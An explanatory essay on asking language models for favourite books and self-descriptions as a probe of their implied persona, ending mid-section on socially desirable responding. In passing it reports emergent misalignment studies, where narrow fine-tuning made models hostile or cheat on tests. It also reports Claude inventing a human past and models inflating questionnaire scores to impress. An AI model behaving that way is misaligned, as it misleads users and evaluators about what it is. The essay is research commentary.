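# Asking language models for their favourites: neutral open-ended prompts as a probe of cultural preference and implied persona

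## What a neutral open-ended prompt is, and where the answer can come from

People ask chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT questions like "If you had to choose just five favorite books, what would they be?" to find out what sort of character the assistant has. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to produce more text. They reason that because a person's five favourite books can reveal their schooling, age and politics, a model's choices may reveal its *persona*, meaning the character, with its traits, background and tastes, that the model's text is consistent with. Guive Assadi, in *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, inferred a persona for Claude from such answers. But a model could give the same five titles for reasons that have little to do with a character.

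### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token that could come next. The surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Chat assistants work this way too. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, stresses that these models continue a sequence of tokens whether or not they have been trained for chat.

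Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in books, news, code and web forums. The result is a *base model*, which only continues text. A base model given the five-books question might continue with a book blogger's list or the next item of a questionnaire. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant with a particular character. The developer supplies dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjusts the model until the assistant's replies are closer to what the developer wants.

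Some developers work on the model's character directly. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, added "character training" with Claude 3. *Claude's Character* (Willison, 2024) quotes the announcement, which lists curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness as intended traits. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, part of an online course on post-training, describes one recipe: developers write down traits, and the model generates questions relevant to a trait, answers them and ranks the answers by how well they fit the trait, without anyone having to mention a favourite book.

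A model receives a user's question with other text around it. Models have no built-in way to tell who is speaking, as Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* explains, so a *chat template* adds fixed markup that separates the user's text from the assistant's. The company or developer that deploys the model usually also puts a *system prompt* before the conversation, with instructions on how to behave. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting, and instead of writing a poem, the model continued the line as if it were inside the metadata of a programming notebook. Someone who leaves out the template is asking something close to the base model, and should not expect the answer to reflect the assistant's taste in books.

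The last step is sampling. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose that each title is a single token and that three titles have probabilities of 60, 25 and 15 per cent at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 81, 14 and 5 per cent. At 0, the model always picks the most likely title, so a hundred repetitions would give the same answer a hundred times and add hardly any new information. Experimenters cannot always choose the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 returns the error "temperature is deprecated for this model" when a request sets it, according to a user's post in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum. A developer's post, *Anyone else hit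 breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, adds that any value other than the default is rejected.

*Test-retest variation* is the change in a model's answers when someone asks the same question again in a fresh conversation. The conversation has to be fresh because otherwise the earlier answer would be part of the text that the model continues.

### Neutral and open-ended

These two words often travel together, but they name separate properties. A *neutral* prompt carries as little information as possible about the asker or the expected answer. An *open-ended* prompt has no list of options and no single correct answer. A prompt can have either property without the other:

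| | Open-ended | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | "If you had to choose just five favorite books, what would they be?" | "Which do you prefer, *Dune* or *Middlemarch*? Reply with the title only." |
| **Not neutral** | "I'm just off a night shift on the rig. What are your five favourite books?" | "My whole philosophy seminar adores *Middlemarch*. Do you prefer it to *Dune*?" |

The closed neutral example is a *forced choice*, meaning the model must pick one of the options. Neutrality comes in degrees, and even the five-books question is not fully neutral, because it is in English with an American spelling and presupposes that whoever answers has favourites.

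Models often decline to commit themselves when asked open-ended questions. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of taste in films, attributes this to post-training, which teaches models to answer questions of value with hedged or evasive language. Forcing a choice avoids the hedging but introduces distortions of its own.

### Four sources of an answer

The simplest explanation of a model's favourites is that they come from the training text. A base model that has to continue "my favourite books are" will produce what people tend to write there. A title's chances therefore depend on how often it appears in lists of favourites and in praise, rather than on how often it is mentioned overall. Tax codes, for example, are mentioned often but rarely praised. If the training text fully explained the answers, asking again would produce the same well-loved titles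 in a slightly different order, and rewording the prompt would change little as long as the topic stayed the same. Models from different companies would largely agree, since they learn from much of the same public text, and so would their base models. However, Marks and colleagues observe that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence the personas of current ones, so a model might name a title because a chatbot had already named it in older transcripts.

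A second possible source is the character that post-training fixed, which is what the questioner hopes to find. It appears as the *default persona* when nothing in the prompt asks for a persona. If the answer comes from this character, individual titles could vary between conversations, but the underlying taste should stay the same when the question is reworded and should extend to films or music. The base model should lack that taste, and an assistant with a different character should answer differently. Agreement between two companies' assistants is only weak evidence against this explanation, because developers mostly train for the same helpful and polite sort of character.

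Cues in the prompt can also shape the answer. *Persona leakage* is the part of an answer that these cues cause, as opposed to the default persona. It includes *user mirroring*, in which the model shifts its persona towards the user it infers. For example, mentioning the night shift on the rig may bring out thrillers. Repeating the prompt doesn't reveal leakage, because the cue is present every time and the leaked answer can be perfectly stable. It changes only when somebody changes the wording or the system prompt, which the person asking may never see. Another model would probably shift in the same direction, because it has learned the same associations between jobs and books.

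Finally, the answer format can affect the answer, which is easy to show in forced choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and found that several strongly favoured one position, regardless of which task was in it. They randomised the order and subtracted the estimated bias. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare abstract values and allowed them to reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Depending on the model, between 48 and 100 per cent of the replies were one or the other. A forced choice would have recorded all of these as preferences. Such weak preferences seem to have been mostly noise. Leaving them out raised the correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's abstract ranking of values and its forced choices in concrete dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the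 models could abstain in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because too few decisions remained to rank the values.

Open-ended lists also have artefacts. The model predicts each title partly from those it has already listed, so a highbrow first title makes highbrow later ones more likely, and five titles are much weaker evidence than five independent answers. Another artefact is *mode collapse*, the concentration of answers on very few options where many would be reasonable. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes it to training on human feedback, on the grounds that such training penalises diversity and rewards consensus. An artefact of format will usually persist when the experimenter repeats the same format, but it should weaken or disappear when they reorder the options or ask for one book instead of five. Models differ in their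 biases, so another model may well not share the artefact.

The prompt's cues, its format, the training text and the model's character can each produce an answer that stays much the same over a hundred repetitions, so stability alone does not show where the answer came from. Rewording the prompt tests whether the answer depends on cues or format. Comparing the model with its base model is a better way to distinguish the influence of the training text from that of the character.

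### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic named an idea that many researchers already held. To predict a novel or a forum thread well, a base model has to model the people in it, so pre-training leaves it able to simulate a vast range of characters. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and a chatbot's user is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

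In its formal version, *the persona selection model* treats this as a matter of probabilities. Pre-training gives the model a distribution over personas, including various hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example then counts as evidence. It raises the weight of hypotheses on which the Assistant would have given that reply and lowers the weight of the rest. What remains is still a distribution, and the text of the conversation goes on shifting it. For a question about favourites one can write this as

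$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} P(\text{answer} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; P(c \mid \text{post-training}, \text{prompt}),$$

where $c$ runs over the possible characters. Three of the four sources have a place in the sum. The training text supplies the characters and their likely tastes, post-training weights the characters, and cues in the prompt change the weights. Artefacts of format have no term of their own. Marks and colleagues treat similar oddities as faults in the performance. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it opened with "No" and then corrected itself, apparently from a strong bias towards "No" on simple arithmetic questions.

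The best evidence for this account is that training can change a model's behaviour more broadly than anyone intended. A model trained to write insecure code can end up expressing a wish to harm people. Another model, which learned to use archaic names for birds, also answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century and the United States had 38 states. These traits go together in ordinary text, so evidence of one is evidence of the other. Similarly, a model that learns to be curious and thoughtful could also acquire such people's taste in books. The account also helps explain *confabulation*, the invention of autobiographical details, because most of the characters in the training text are human. For example, a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

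Later work mostly fits this account, though it studies values and traits such as malice and flattery, not taste. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a trait. Directions from early in the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B could still push the finished assistant towards the trait. The "Assistant Axis", a direction that separates assistant-like characters from others, also exists before post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to instil the desired values from the start of pre-training. At the end of that stage, the model scored 52.1 per cent on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training. Selecting one character also does not delete the others. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out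 in *LLM Persona Unlearning* that explicit prompts can still bring them out.

Marks and colleagues do not hold that the Assistant is a single coherent persona or that the model always stays in character, and they leave open whether the character accounts for everything the system does. In one of their experiments, though, the Assistant's preferences affected text written in the user's voice. They wrote a user's message announcing a coin flip, where heads would lead to a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and tails to one it dislikes, and had the model finish the user's sentence. It continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent, while the base model typically gave each outcome about half the time.

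### What the word "preference" commits one to

Researchers can use the answers without believing any of this. On the cautious reading, an *elicited preference* is a regularity in what a model names or chooses when asked, with no claim that it feels anything. Wang and colleagues take this approach and speak of dispositions to choose one thing over another, to avoid the question of whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure.

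Even this modest sense requires some consistency, which models do not always show. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can reason well and still make choices that reveal no stable preference, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) takes such inconsistency as a sign that one model contains several rankings. Several rankings are roughly what we would expect from a distribution over personas, and they would mean that a question about the model's favourite has more than one right answer. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) also raises the possibility that a displayed preference belongs to the persona and not to the model.

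The evidence is mixed on whether anything like wanting lies behind the regularity. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that models did not seem to work better for outcomes they had said they preferred, although telling a model that it was "world-class" at the task did change the quality of its essays and grant abstracts. Gilg and colleagues, however, found a direction inside the model Gemma-3-27B that behaves like an evaluation. When they added it to the text of one task and subtracted it from the text of the other, the probability that the model chose the first task reached about 0.99. With the signs reversed, it fell to about 0.01. When the model was prompted to adopt an evil persona, harmful tasks scored higher than benign ones along the same direction. So something inside the model tracks what the current persona favours and helps cause its choices, though this is not evidence of feeling.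 Both studies also concern tasks that the model goes on to carry out, whereas nothing further depends on the title a model names when asked for its favourite book.

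## Five favourite books: a probe of Claude

When Assadi asked Claude for its five favourite books in 2025, it named *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and self-reference; *The Remains of the Day* by Kazuo Ishiguro; *Invisible Cities* by Italo Calvino; *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*; and *A Pattern Language*, a handbook of architecture and town planning. He asked about other tastes as well:

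| Question | Claude's answers |
|---|---|
| Bands and musicians | Pink Floyd, Radiohead, Stevie Wonder, Miles Davis, Björk |
| Films | *The Shawshank Redemption*, *Spirited Away*, *The Godfather*, *Inception*, *Casablanca* |
| Car | Subaru Outback |
| Beers | Weihenstephaner Hefeweissbier, Orval Trappist Ale, a local craft IPA |
| Dream cities | San Francisco, Kyoto, Amsterdam |

Assadi thought these sounded like the tastes of "an idealized liberal knowledge worker from Berkeley" who went to college, has travelled widely, is good with feelings and can't decide whether to be a software engineer or a philosophy professor. He says that the answers varied a good deal when he asked again but the kind of taste stayed the same, and that Claude would never pick Natty Light, a cheap American lager, unless the question was extremely leading.

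The essay leaves out much of what a reader would need to check this. Assadi doesn't say how many times he asked each question, which version of Claude he used, or how he accessed it, so a system prompt may have come before the question. Each row of his table shows one set of answers, which could be the most frequent set or just the one he kept. He also reports no answers from other assistants, so readers can't use the table to tell Claude's taste from what chatbots generally say.

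Some rows are also much more revealing than others. Many people love *The Shawshank Redemption*, *The Godfather*, *Inception* and *Casablanca*, and a base model continuing "my favourite films are" would probably list several of them. They suit a knowledge worker from Berkeley no better than a dentist in Leeds. *A Pattern Language*, Orval and the Subaru are better evidence, because fewer people would name them and those who do have more in common.

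Assadi, a longtime Berkeley resident, adds that Claude has a favourite café there. In many of his separate conversations with Claude about a story that took place in Berkeley, it suggested setting a scene at Caffè Strada, though the prompt had already supplied the city.

### Invented memories

Assadi also collected confabulations, some from his own prompting and others from Twitter. In these, Claude has a Japanese wife who approves of something from the grocery chain Trader Joe's, has divorced parents who still bring up old grievances, and sneezes in bright sunlight. It speaks as an Italian-American about the restaurant chain Olive Garden. It has lived in San Francisco, and on a visit there it got a last-minute invitation to a party that Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist popular with AI researchers, wrote about on his website. It used to be a postdoc, and it defends philosophy professors as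 one of them. Assadi notes that he has never seen Claude speak as a teenage mother, a long-haul truck driver or a person from rural Alberta.

The details don't add up to one biography, since Claude claims both to live in Thailand and to visit San Francisco. They mostly have education and class in common. Even that pattern is hard to interpret, because the details often seem to come from the topic of the conversation. Claude claimed to live in Thailand while giving advice about people who sell electronics there, and to be a former postdoc while discussing gifts for somebody new, apparently a postdoc. It would be most likely to claim a truck driver's memories in a conversation about trucks, and Assadi doesn't say whether his collection includes any such conversations.

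People also post the replies that amuse them, so we can't tell from the collection how often Claude invents a past or which pasts are most common. Marks and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as if it were human. Some of this habit isn't specific to Claude. They also cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, so a model can evidently adopt a human persona without Anthropic's character training.

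### From a phrase to a bookshelf

Assadi doubts that anyone at Anthropic told Claude to like certain beers or deliberately trained it to be from Berkeley. His explanation is that seemingly unrelated traits are correlated in people. Someone's politics partly predict whether they prefer Starbucks or Dunkin' Donuts, and some kinds of music are more popular in some social classes than in others. These correlations appear in text, so a model learns them when it learns to predict text.

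Post-training then supplies examples of how the Assistant speaks. Assadi's example is the phrase "human flourishing". "The improvement of mankind" and "the progress of civilization" express much the same idea, but other kinds of people use those phrases. A model trained to use "human flourishing" therefore also learns something about the speaker, and it fills in the speaker's books, beers and memories from what it has learned about people who talk like that.

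He had seen a crude version of this in role-play. He gave a model a 300-word description of a character from a story he was writing. The description mentioned that she was half French, and in her first reply she started talking about wine and cheese for no reason. When he put the whole story into the prompt instead, the model played her well, even in situations far from the plot. Assadi concludes that a model with little information falls back on stereotypes, and he applies the same idea to the extremist outbursts of xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025. In his view, Claude is a well-rounded character because Anthropic did a better job of training one. But Anthropic could have trained a different character, such as one that dreams of living in Dubai. Claude knows *Lolita* and *Twilight* well enough to discuss them as plausibly as it discusses its favourites.

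A small calculation shows how the argument works. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that the Assistant could be one of two characters, a Berkeley knowledge worker ($B$) or a reader with mainstream tastes ($M$), and that before post-training the probability of $B$ is 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence $e$ multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two characters:

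$$\frac{P(B \mid e)}{P(M \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid B)}{P(e \mid M)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(M)}.$$

If $B$ is six times as likely as $M$ to say "human flourishing", training on the phrase raises the odds to 6 to 4, and the probability of $B$ to 0.6. Now suppose that $B$ would list *Gödel, Escher, Bach* among five favourites with probability 0.30 and $M$ with probability 0.03. Before training, the chance of seeing the book was

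$$0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.03 = 0.084,$$

and afterwards it is

$$0.6 \times 0.30 + 0.4 \times 0.03 = 0.192.$$

The book's chances have more than doubled, although no training example mentioned it.

Someone who reads Claude's answers must reason in the opposite direction. Suppose this reader knows nothing about the training and also starts from odds of 1 to 4. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* is ten times as likely from $B$ as from $M$, so seeing it moves the odds to 10 to 4, or a probability of 71 per cent. The next book, *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, has a probability of 0.20 from $B$ and 0.02 from $M$. If the two books were independent, the odds would rise tenfold again, to 25 to 1, and the reader would be 96 per cent sure.

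But the two books share many readers. A mainstream reader who has already named *Gödel, Escher, Bach* is fonder of mathematics than most, and might add Feynman with probability 0.20 instead of 0.02. For a Berkeley knowledge worker who has named it, the probability might be 0.40. The second book then only doubles the odds, to 5 to 1, or 83 per cent. Many of the roughly twenty answers in Assadi's table overlap like this.

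The calculation also compares only two characters. An AI interested in its own workings might be at least as likely as anyone in Berkeley to name a book about how minds arise from formal systems. Evidence that favours $B$ over $M$ doesn't rule out this third character.

### What else changes when training is narrow

Assadi didn't train a model to test his explanation, but other researchers have run relevant experiments. They fine-tuned models, which means they trained finished models further on a small set of examples, and then looked at what else had changed. The results on insecure code and archaic bird names in the previous section came from experiments like these. When narrow training makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations, researchers call it *emergent misalignment*.

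One variation fits Assadi's argument particularly well. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which the model learned from the same insecure code but no longer became broadly harmful when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code. The replies were the same, but a programmer who secretly plants a flaw is a different sort of person from one who writes it on request. So the model seems to have learned from what the replies implied about the speaker, as it would also need to do with "human flourishing".

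In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) asked misaligned models open-ended questions about art, music and atmosphere. The models had already become misaligned through other training, on medical disinformation, lies or cheating on tests. They tended to prefer things that most people dislike, and they stated preferences much more readily than ordinary models did. Assadi's explanation runs in the same direction, from values to taste.

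Woodruff then ran the reverse experiment, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 only on unpopular but harmless answers to questions about taste. After this training, 15.9 per cent of the model's answers to the questions from the original emergent misalignment paper were misaligned. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, had a notably smaller effect. The difference remained when the model stated its unpopular tastes mildly and explained them at length, and it also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

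One reader of Woodruff's note suggested that the model might have learned to be provocative. Someone who names an unfashionable band to get a reaction might also say they would invite Hitler to a dinner party, whereas someone who is embarrassed to name it probably just likes the band. Another reader asked whether the model had become evil or merely fond of unpopular opinions, and proposed testing it on views that are unpopular but decent. Neither interpretation would weaken Assadi's argument much, because taste and opinions still change together in both, but they make it less certain which character the model inferred.

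Qureshi, who interviewed the researcher Owain Evans, describes a still odder result. Evans's team added 90 innocuous biographical facts to a model's training data, such as a favourite soup and a favourite composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and after training the model identified as him. Each fact alone would fit many people, but together they pointed to only one. Assadi's argument depends on the same kind of inference from weaker clues, since "human flourishing" suggests a milieu rather than a person.

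Most of this research concerns bad characters, but Claude's character is supposed to be good. *Some Generalizations of Emergent Misalignment*, a student project from a Harvard course on AI safety, found in preliminary tests that training a model on well-judged answers about bioethics also improved its answers about environmental policy. Traits other than malice also carry over from one field to another. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models learned a character from examples in a single field and showed it in others, such as health, careers and car maintenance. Flattery and confidently making things up carried over much more strongly than evil did.

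One reason for the spread may be that a general change is easier to learn. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, models can learn to misbehave only within the narrow task, but the general solution is more stable and more efficient. The paper also reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. That is a reason to be a little wary of Assadi's argument, which explains Claude's tastes after the fact and would have sounded equally good if Claude had named *Walden* and a Toyota Prius.

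Later work tries to measure how far a trained character spreads. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a persona appears on prompts like those in training ($p_{\text{near}}$) with how often it appears on unlike ones ($p_{\text{far}}$). When the training could change every layer of the model, the two rates often followed a straight line after a transformation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{far}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{near}}),$$

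where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into the matching position on a bell curve. A larger $b$ means that the persona on unlike prompts rises faster as it rises on familiar ones. For an unsafe persona, $b$ was larger when the training changed only early layers than when it changed only later ones. The amount of spread therefore depends on how the developer trains the model, as well as on what the examples imply about the speaker.

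How widely training spreads also depends on which character the developer trains. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models learned a behaviour while instructions gave them a persona such as "Playful Mentor" or "Competitor". When an earlier stage of training had brought that persona closer to the model's default, the behaviour spread more widely in all nine conditions. For cheating on tests under "Competitor", the earlier stage reduced the measure of how confined the behaviour was to its training context from 34.6 points to 2.0. Anthropic trains the default persona directly, so these results suggest that its training should spread widely.

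None of these experiments trained a model on phrases like "human flourishing" and then asked it about books. A direct test would train one copy of a base model on a description of a good assistant in Anthropic's vocabulary and another on the same description in the vocabulary of, say, a Methodist minister, then compare the favourite books they name. Anthropic certainly trains Claude on prose in its own vocabulary. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) state in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. They also list several Claude models as authors, so a newer Claude may pick up part of its milieu from older ones.

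### The mirroring objection

A commenter on Assadi's essay warned that Claude might be taking Assadi for a Berkeley knowledge worker and changing its persona to match, because word choice and sentence structure reveal a writer's social background. The objection relies on the same correlations as Assadi's own argument, since a model that can infer who the Assistant is from phrases in its training data can also infer who the user is from phrases in the prompt.

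Assadi agreed that such mirroring is real. He thought it affected the invented memories more than the tastes, but didn't fully explain either one. On the tastes, he pointed out that his prompts, such as the five-books question, were very neutral and gave little hint of who he was.

This makes it unlikely that Claude had recognised a Berkeley resident in particular, but it doesn't show that Claude would give everyone the same answer. Assadi says that neutral, professional-sounding English is enough to evoke the persona, but knowledge workers write that way. The persona may be Claude's default or its response to that style, and it's impossible to tell which from prompts that all use that style. When Assadi then asked in French, he got "a pretty different answer". He doesn't say which books Claude named, and a single attempt could differ by chance, but the result is some evidence that Claude's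 taste depends on the prompt.

On the memories, Assadi replied that people from other places had elicited many of them, and that most still fitted the Berkeley persona. This is a better reply, although people who post Claude's mistakes on Twitter may have similar education and work even if they live far apart. His handling of the exceptions is less convincing. He suggested that the Claude who lived in Thailand sounded like an expatriate. That might be true, but if the persona can be an expatriate anywhere, the hypothesis is hard to refute. In another case, Claude claimed to be Indian while giving fitness advice to an Indian user. Claude may simply have been mirroring the user, but Assadi happened to know that the user lived in Berkeley, and he found the case very hard to interpret.

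In a small experiment, he also gave Claude descriptions of different places and watched for claims to have been there. A scene from one of his own stories, set on the California coast just south of San Francisco, consistently produced remarks such as "as someone who has spent a lot of time in this area". A passage about a protected area in Mongolia, from the book *The Amur River*, never produced such remarks. He learned little from passages about the Florida Everglades, because they came from famous books and Claude discussed their literary history instead.

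This time the same person asked about both passages. Claude didn't claim to know Mongolia, so it doesn't claim to know every place it reads about. But the passages differed in more than location. Assadi, who is from Berkeley, wrote the California scene himself as fiction, while the Mongolian one came from a published travel book, which Claude may have recognised as it did the books about the Everglades. Also, far more people who write in English have spent time on the Californian coast than in a Mongolian nature reserve, so a base model might show the same difference. A fairer test would have one writer describe several places in unpublished passages of similar length, including places as familiar to English-speaking writers as California but culturally far from it. Assadi said he wanted to try more geographies.

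Anthropic's own data confirm that Claude often goes along with its users. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of real conversations with Claude, found that it strongly supported the user's values in 28.2 per cent of responses, mildly supported them in 14.5 per cent and strongly resisted them in 3.0 per cent. Claude mirrored users' values mostly when it supported them, and tended to answer with similar values in expressive or personal writing. A request for favourite books is fairly personal, but Assadi's version gives Claude almost no values to mirror. The figures are therefore more relevant to the invented memories, many of which came up in conversations where users had already revealed something about themselves.

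### The book question on newer models

The closest thing to a repeat on 2026 models is Opper's *You get to choose three books to read*, a poll in which the company put one question to 21 models and published one answer from each. It asked which three books the model would choose and why. The five Claude models answered as follows:

| Model | Books |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | *Gödel, Escher, Bach*; *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*; *Blindsight* |
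| Claude Opus 4.5 | *Gödel, Escher, Bach*; *The Brothers Karamazov*; *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | *Gödel, Escher, Bach*; *The Brothers Karamazov*; *Thinking, Fast and Slow* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | *Gödel, Escher, Bach*; *One Hundred Years of Solitude*; *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | *Middlemarch*; *The Brothers Karamazov*; Montaigne's *Essays* |

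Four of the five Claude models chose *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and none of the 16 other models did. If four of the 21 models had named the book at random, the chance that all four would be Claude models is 5 in 5,985, or about 1 in 1,200. This figure overstates the case somewhat, because Assadi's list offered five titles to look for and models from one company are not independent of each other. But every model got the same question from the same asker, and the companies' training text overlaps heavily, so something specific to Claude, most likely its post-training, seems to make it favour this book. Seven of the other models chose Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* and six chose Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, while no Claude model chose either book.

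None of the other four books on Assadi's list recurred among the Claudes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 named *Invisible Cities* once, and no model named the other three. Some difference was to be expected, since three choices leave less room for overlap than five, and a book one would choose to read isn't quite the same as a favourite.

The models' reasons raise a larger problem for the Berkeley reading. All four Claudes that chose *Gödel, Escher, Bach* said that it was of special interest to an AI or that it would help them understand their own nature. None of the other 17 models gave being an AI as a reason for any choice. This is the third character from the calculation above, an AI that is curious about minds. It explains the most distinctive title on Assadi's list without reference to California, but it doesn't explain the Subaru. A model may also compose its reason to suit a title it has already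 written, so we can't tell from the reasons which character produced the choice.

Claude Opus 4.7 chose two long novels and a volume of essays, and praised Montaigne as the nearest thing to a wise friend. These could be the philosophy professor's favourites, with none of the software engineer's. But one answer isn't enough to show whether the persona has changed, because even a model that named *Gödel, Escher, Bach* seven times out of ten would leave it out three times.

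Opper's *What are the three most transformative books ever* used a different question, and GPT-5.5 named the Bible, the Qur'an and Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Another answer included Newton's *Principia*. Hardly any of the choices in the three-books poll were of this kind, so the models were not simply listing the most important books they knew.

*Aesthetically Phenotyping the Claudes* matches books to the models' writing instead of asking for favourites. The project had six Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, write freely with almost no prompt. Each of the six then read samples of the writing and suggested 20 books it called to mind, and Opus 4.6 made the final selection. Every model ended up with a different list. But Claudes proposed all the titles, so a book could be on a list because of the writing or because Claudes tend to recommend it. Having the same six models suggest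 books for free writing by people from different backgrounds would show how much of the lists comes from that tendency.

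## Names and self-descriptions: asking models who they are

Researchers can ask a model directly what it is like, as psychologists ask people, instead of inferring a persona from a list of books. *Chatbots with personality?*, a 2026 press release from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, summarises one such study, published in *Scientific Reports* by the psychologists Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff. They put questions in German to 70 people and seven models: OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4o, Google's Gemma 2 and Gemini 2.5, Microsoft's Orca 2 and Phi-3, and Meta's Llama-3.

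The participants first rated statements about their self-esteem and the *Big Five*, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A low score for neuroticism means emotional stability. They then answered open-ended questions about their interests, hopes for the future and typical behaviour under stress. The researchers questioned each model ten times, so they had 70 texts by models to compare with 70 by people.

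Compared with the people, the models presented themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable. Their profiles stayed fairly consistent over the ten repetitions, though the release gives no figure for this. Earlier findings on consistency are mixed. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, reported limited stability over time, whereas the review *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* counts reproducible profiles that differ between models as the field's most robust finding. Consistency also makes the Mainz sample look larger than it is. Ten similar self-descriptions from Gemma 2 are little more informative about language models in general than one, so the comparison is closer to seven respondents against 70.

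Ten people and six chatbots then read the self-descriptions, rated each writer's personality and guessed whether the writer was a human or a chatbot. The people guessed correctly 83 per cent of the time and the chatbots 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Gemma and Gemini did about as well as the average person. Both groups tended to answer "human", so they mistook chatbots for people more often than they mistook people for chatbots.

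The human judges said they relied mainly on the length of the models' texts and their stilted, technical or analytical language. A computer analysis found that the models used more function words, such as articles and prepositions, and more expressions of time, while people wrote more about leisure, feelings and relationships. Human judges also scored the models higher than the people on every trait, above all on emotional stability. The models therefore make a good impression in free prose as well as on rating scales. But a long, orderly answer about stress may look calm because assistants write long, orderly answers about everything. Giving all participants the same word limit would remove part of that cue.

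Most of the seven models are old. ChatGPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and Orca 2 from 2023, the newest is Gemini 2.5 from 2025, and none is a Claude or Grok model. The 83 and 67 per cent figures are therefore weak evidence of how well anyone would recognise the models of late 2026. The flattering profile has persisted in models at least as recent as GPT-5.

### Why the profile is so flattering

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives average Big Five scores for three OpenAI models over 20 repetitions each, alongside scores from an earlier study of people. The scale runs from 1 to 5.

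| Trait | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

The standard deviation of conscientiousness among the people was 0.73, so GPT-5 scored about 1.6 standard deviations above the average person.

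One explanation is that the scores describe the default persona accurately. Developers want an assistant that is diligent, kind and calm, and if a model has learned to write like one, its answers may reflect those traits. Another is *socially desirable responding*, in which a respondent picks the answer that makes the best impression, as people do in job applications. A model might do this because post-training rewards replies that people approve of, which would discourage answers such as "I often leave my work unfinished".

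Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far models can push their scores in this direction. They wrote 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and had nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families play each one. Every persona filled in the same questionnaire twice, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make a really good impression. For each model and trait, the size of the effect is

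$$d_z = \frac{\overline{\Delta}}{s_\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in one persona's score between the two instructions, $\overline{\Delta}$ is the average change over the 50 personas and $s_\Delta$ is its standard deviation. The sign is set so that a positive value always means a more desirable profile. If scores rose by 1.2 points on average with a standard deviation of 0.6, $d_z$ would be 2.

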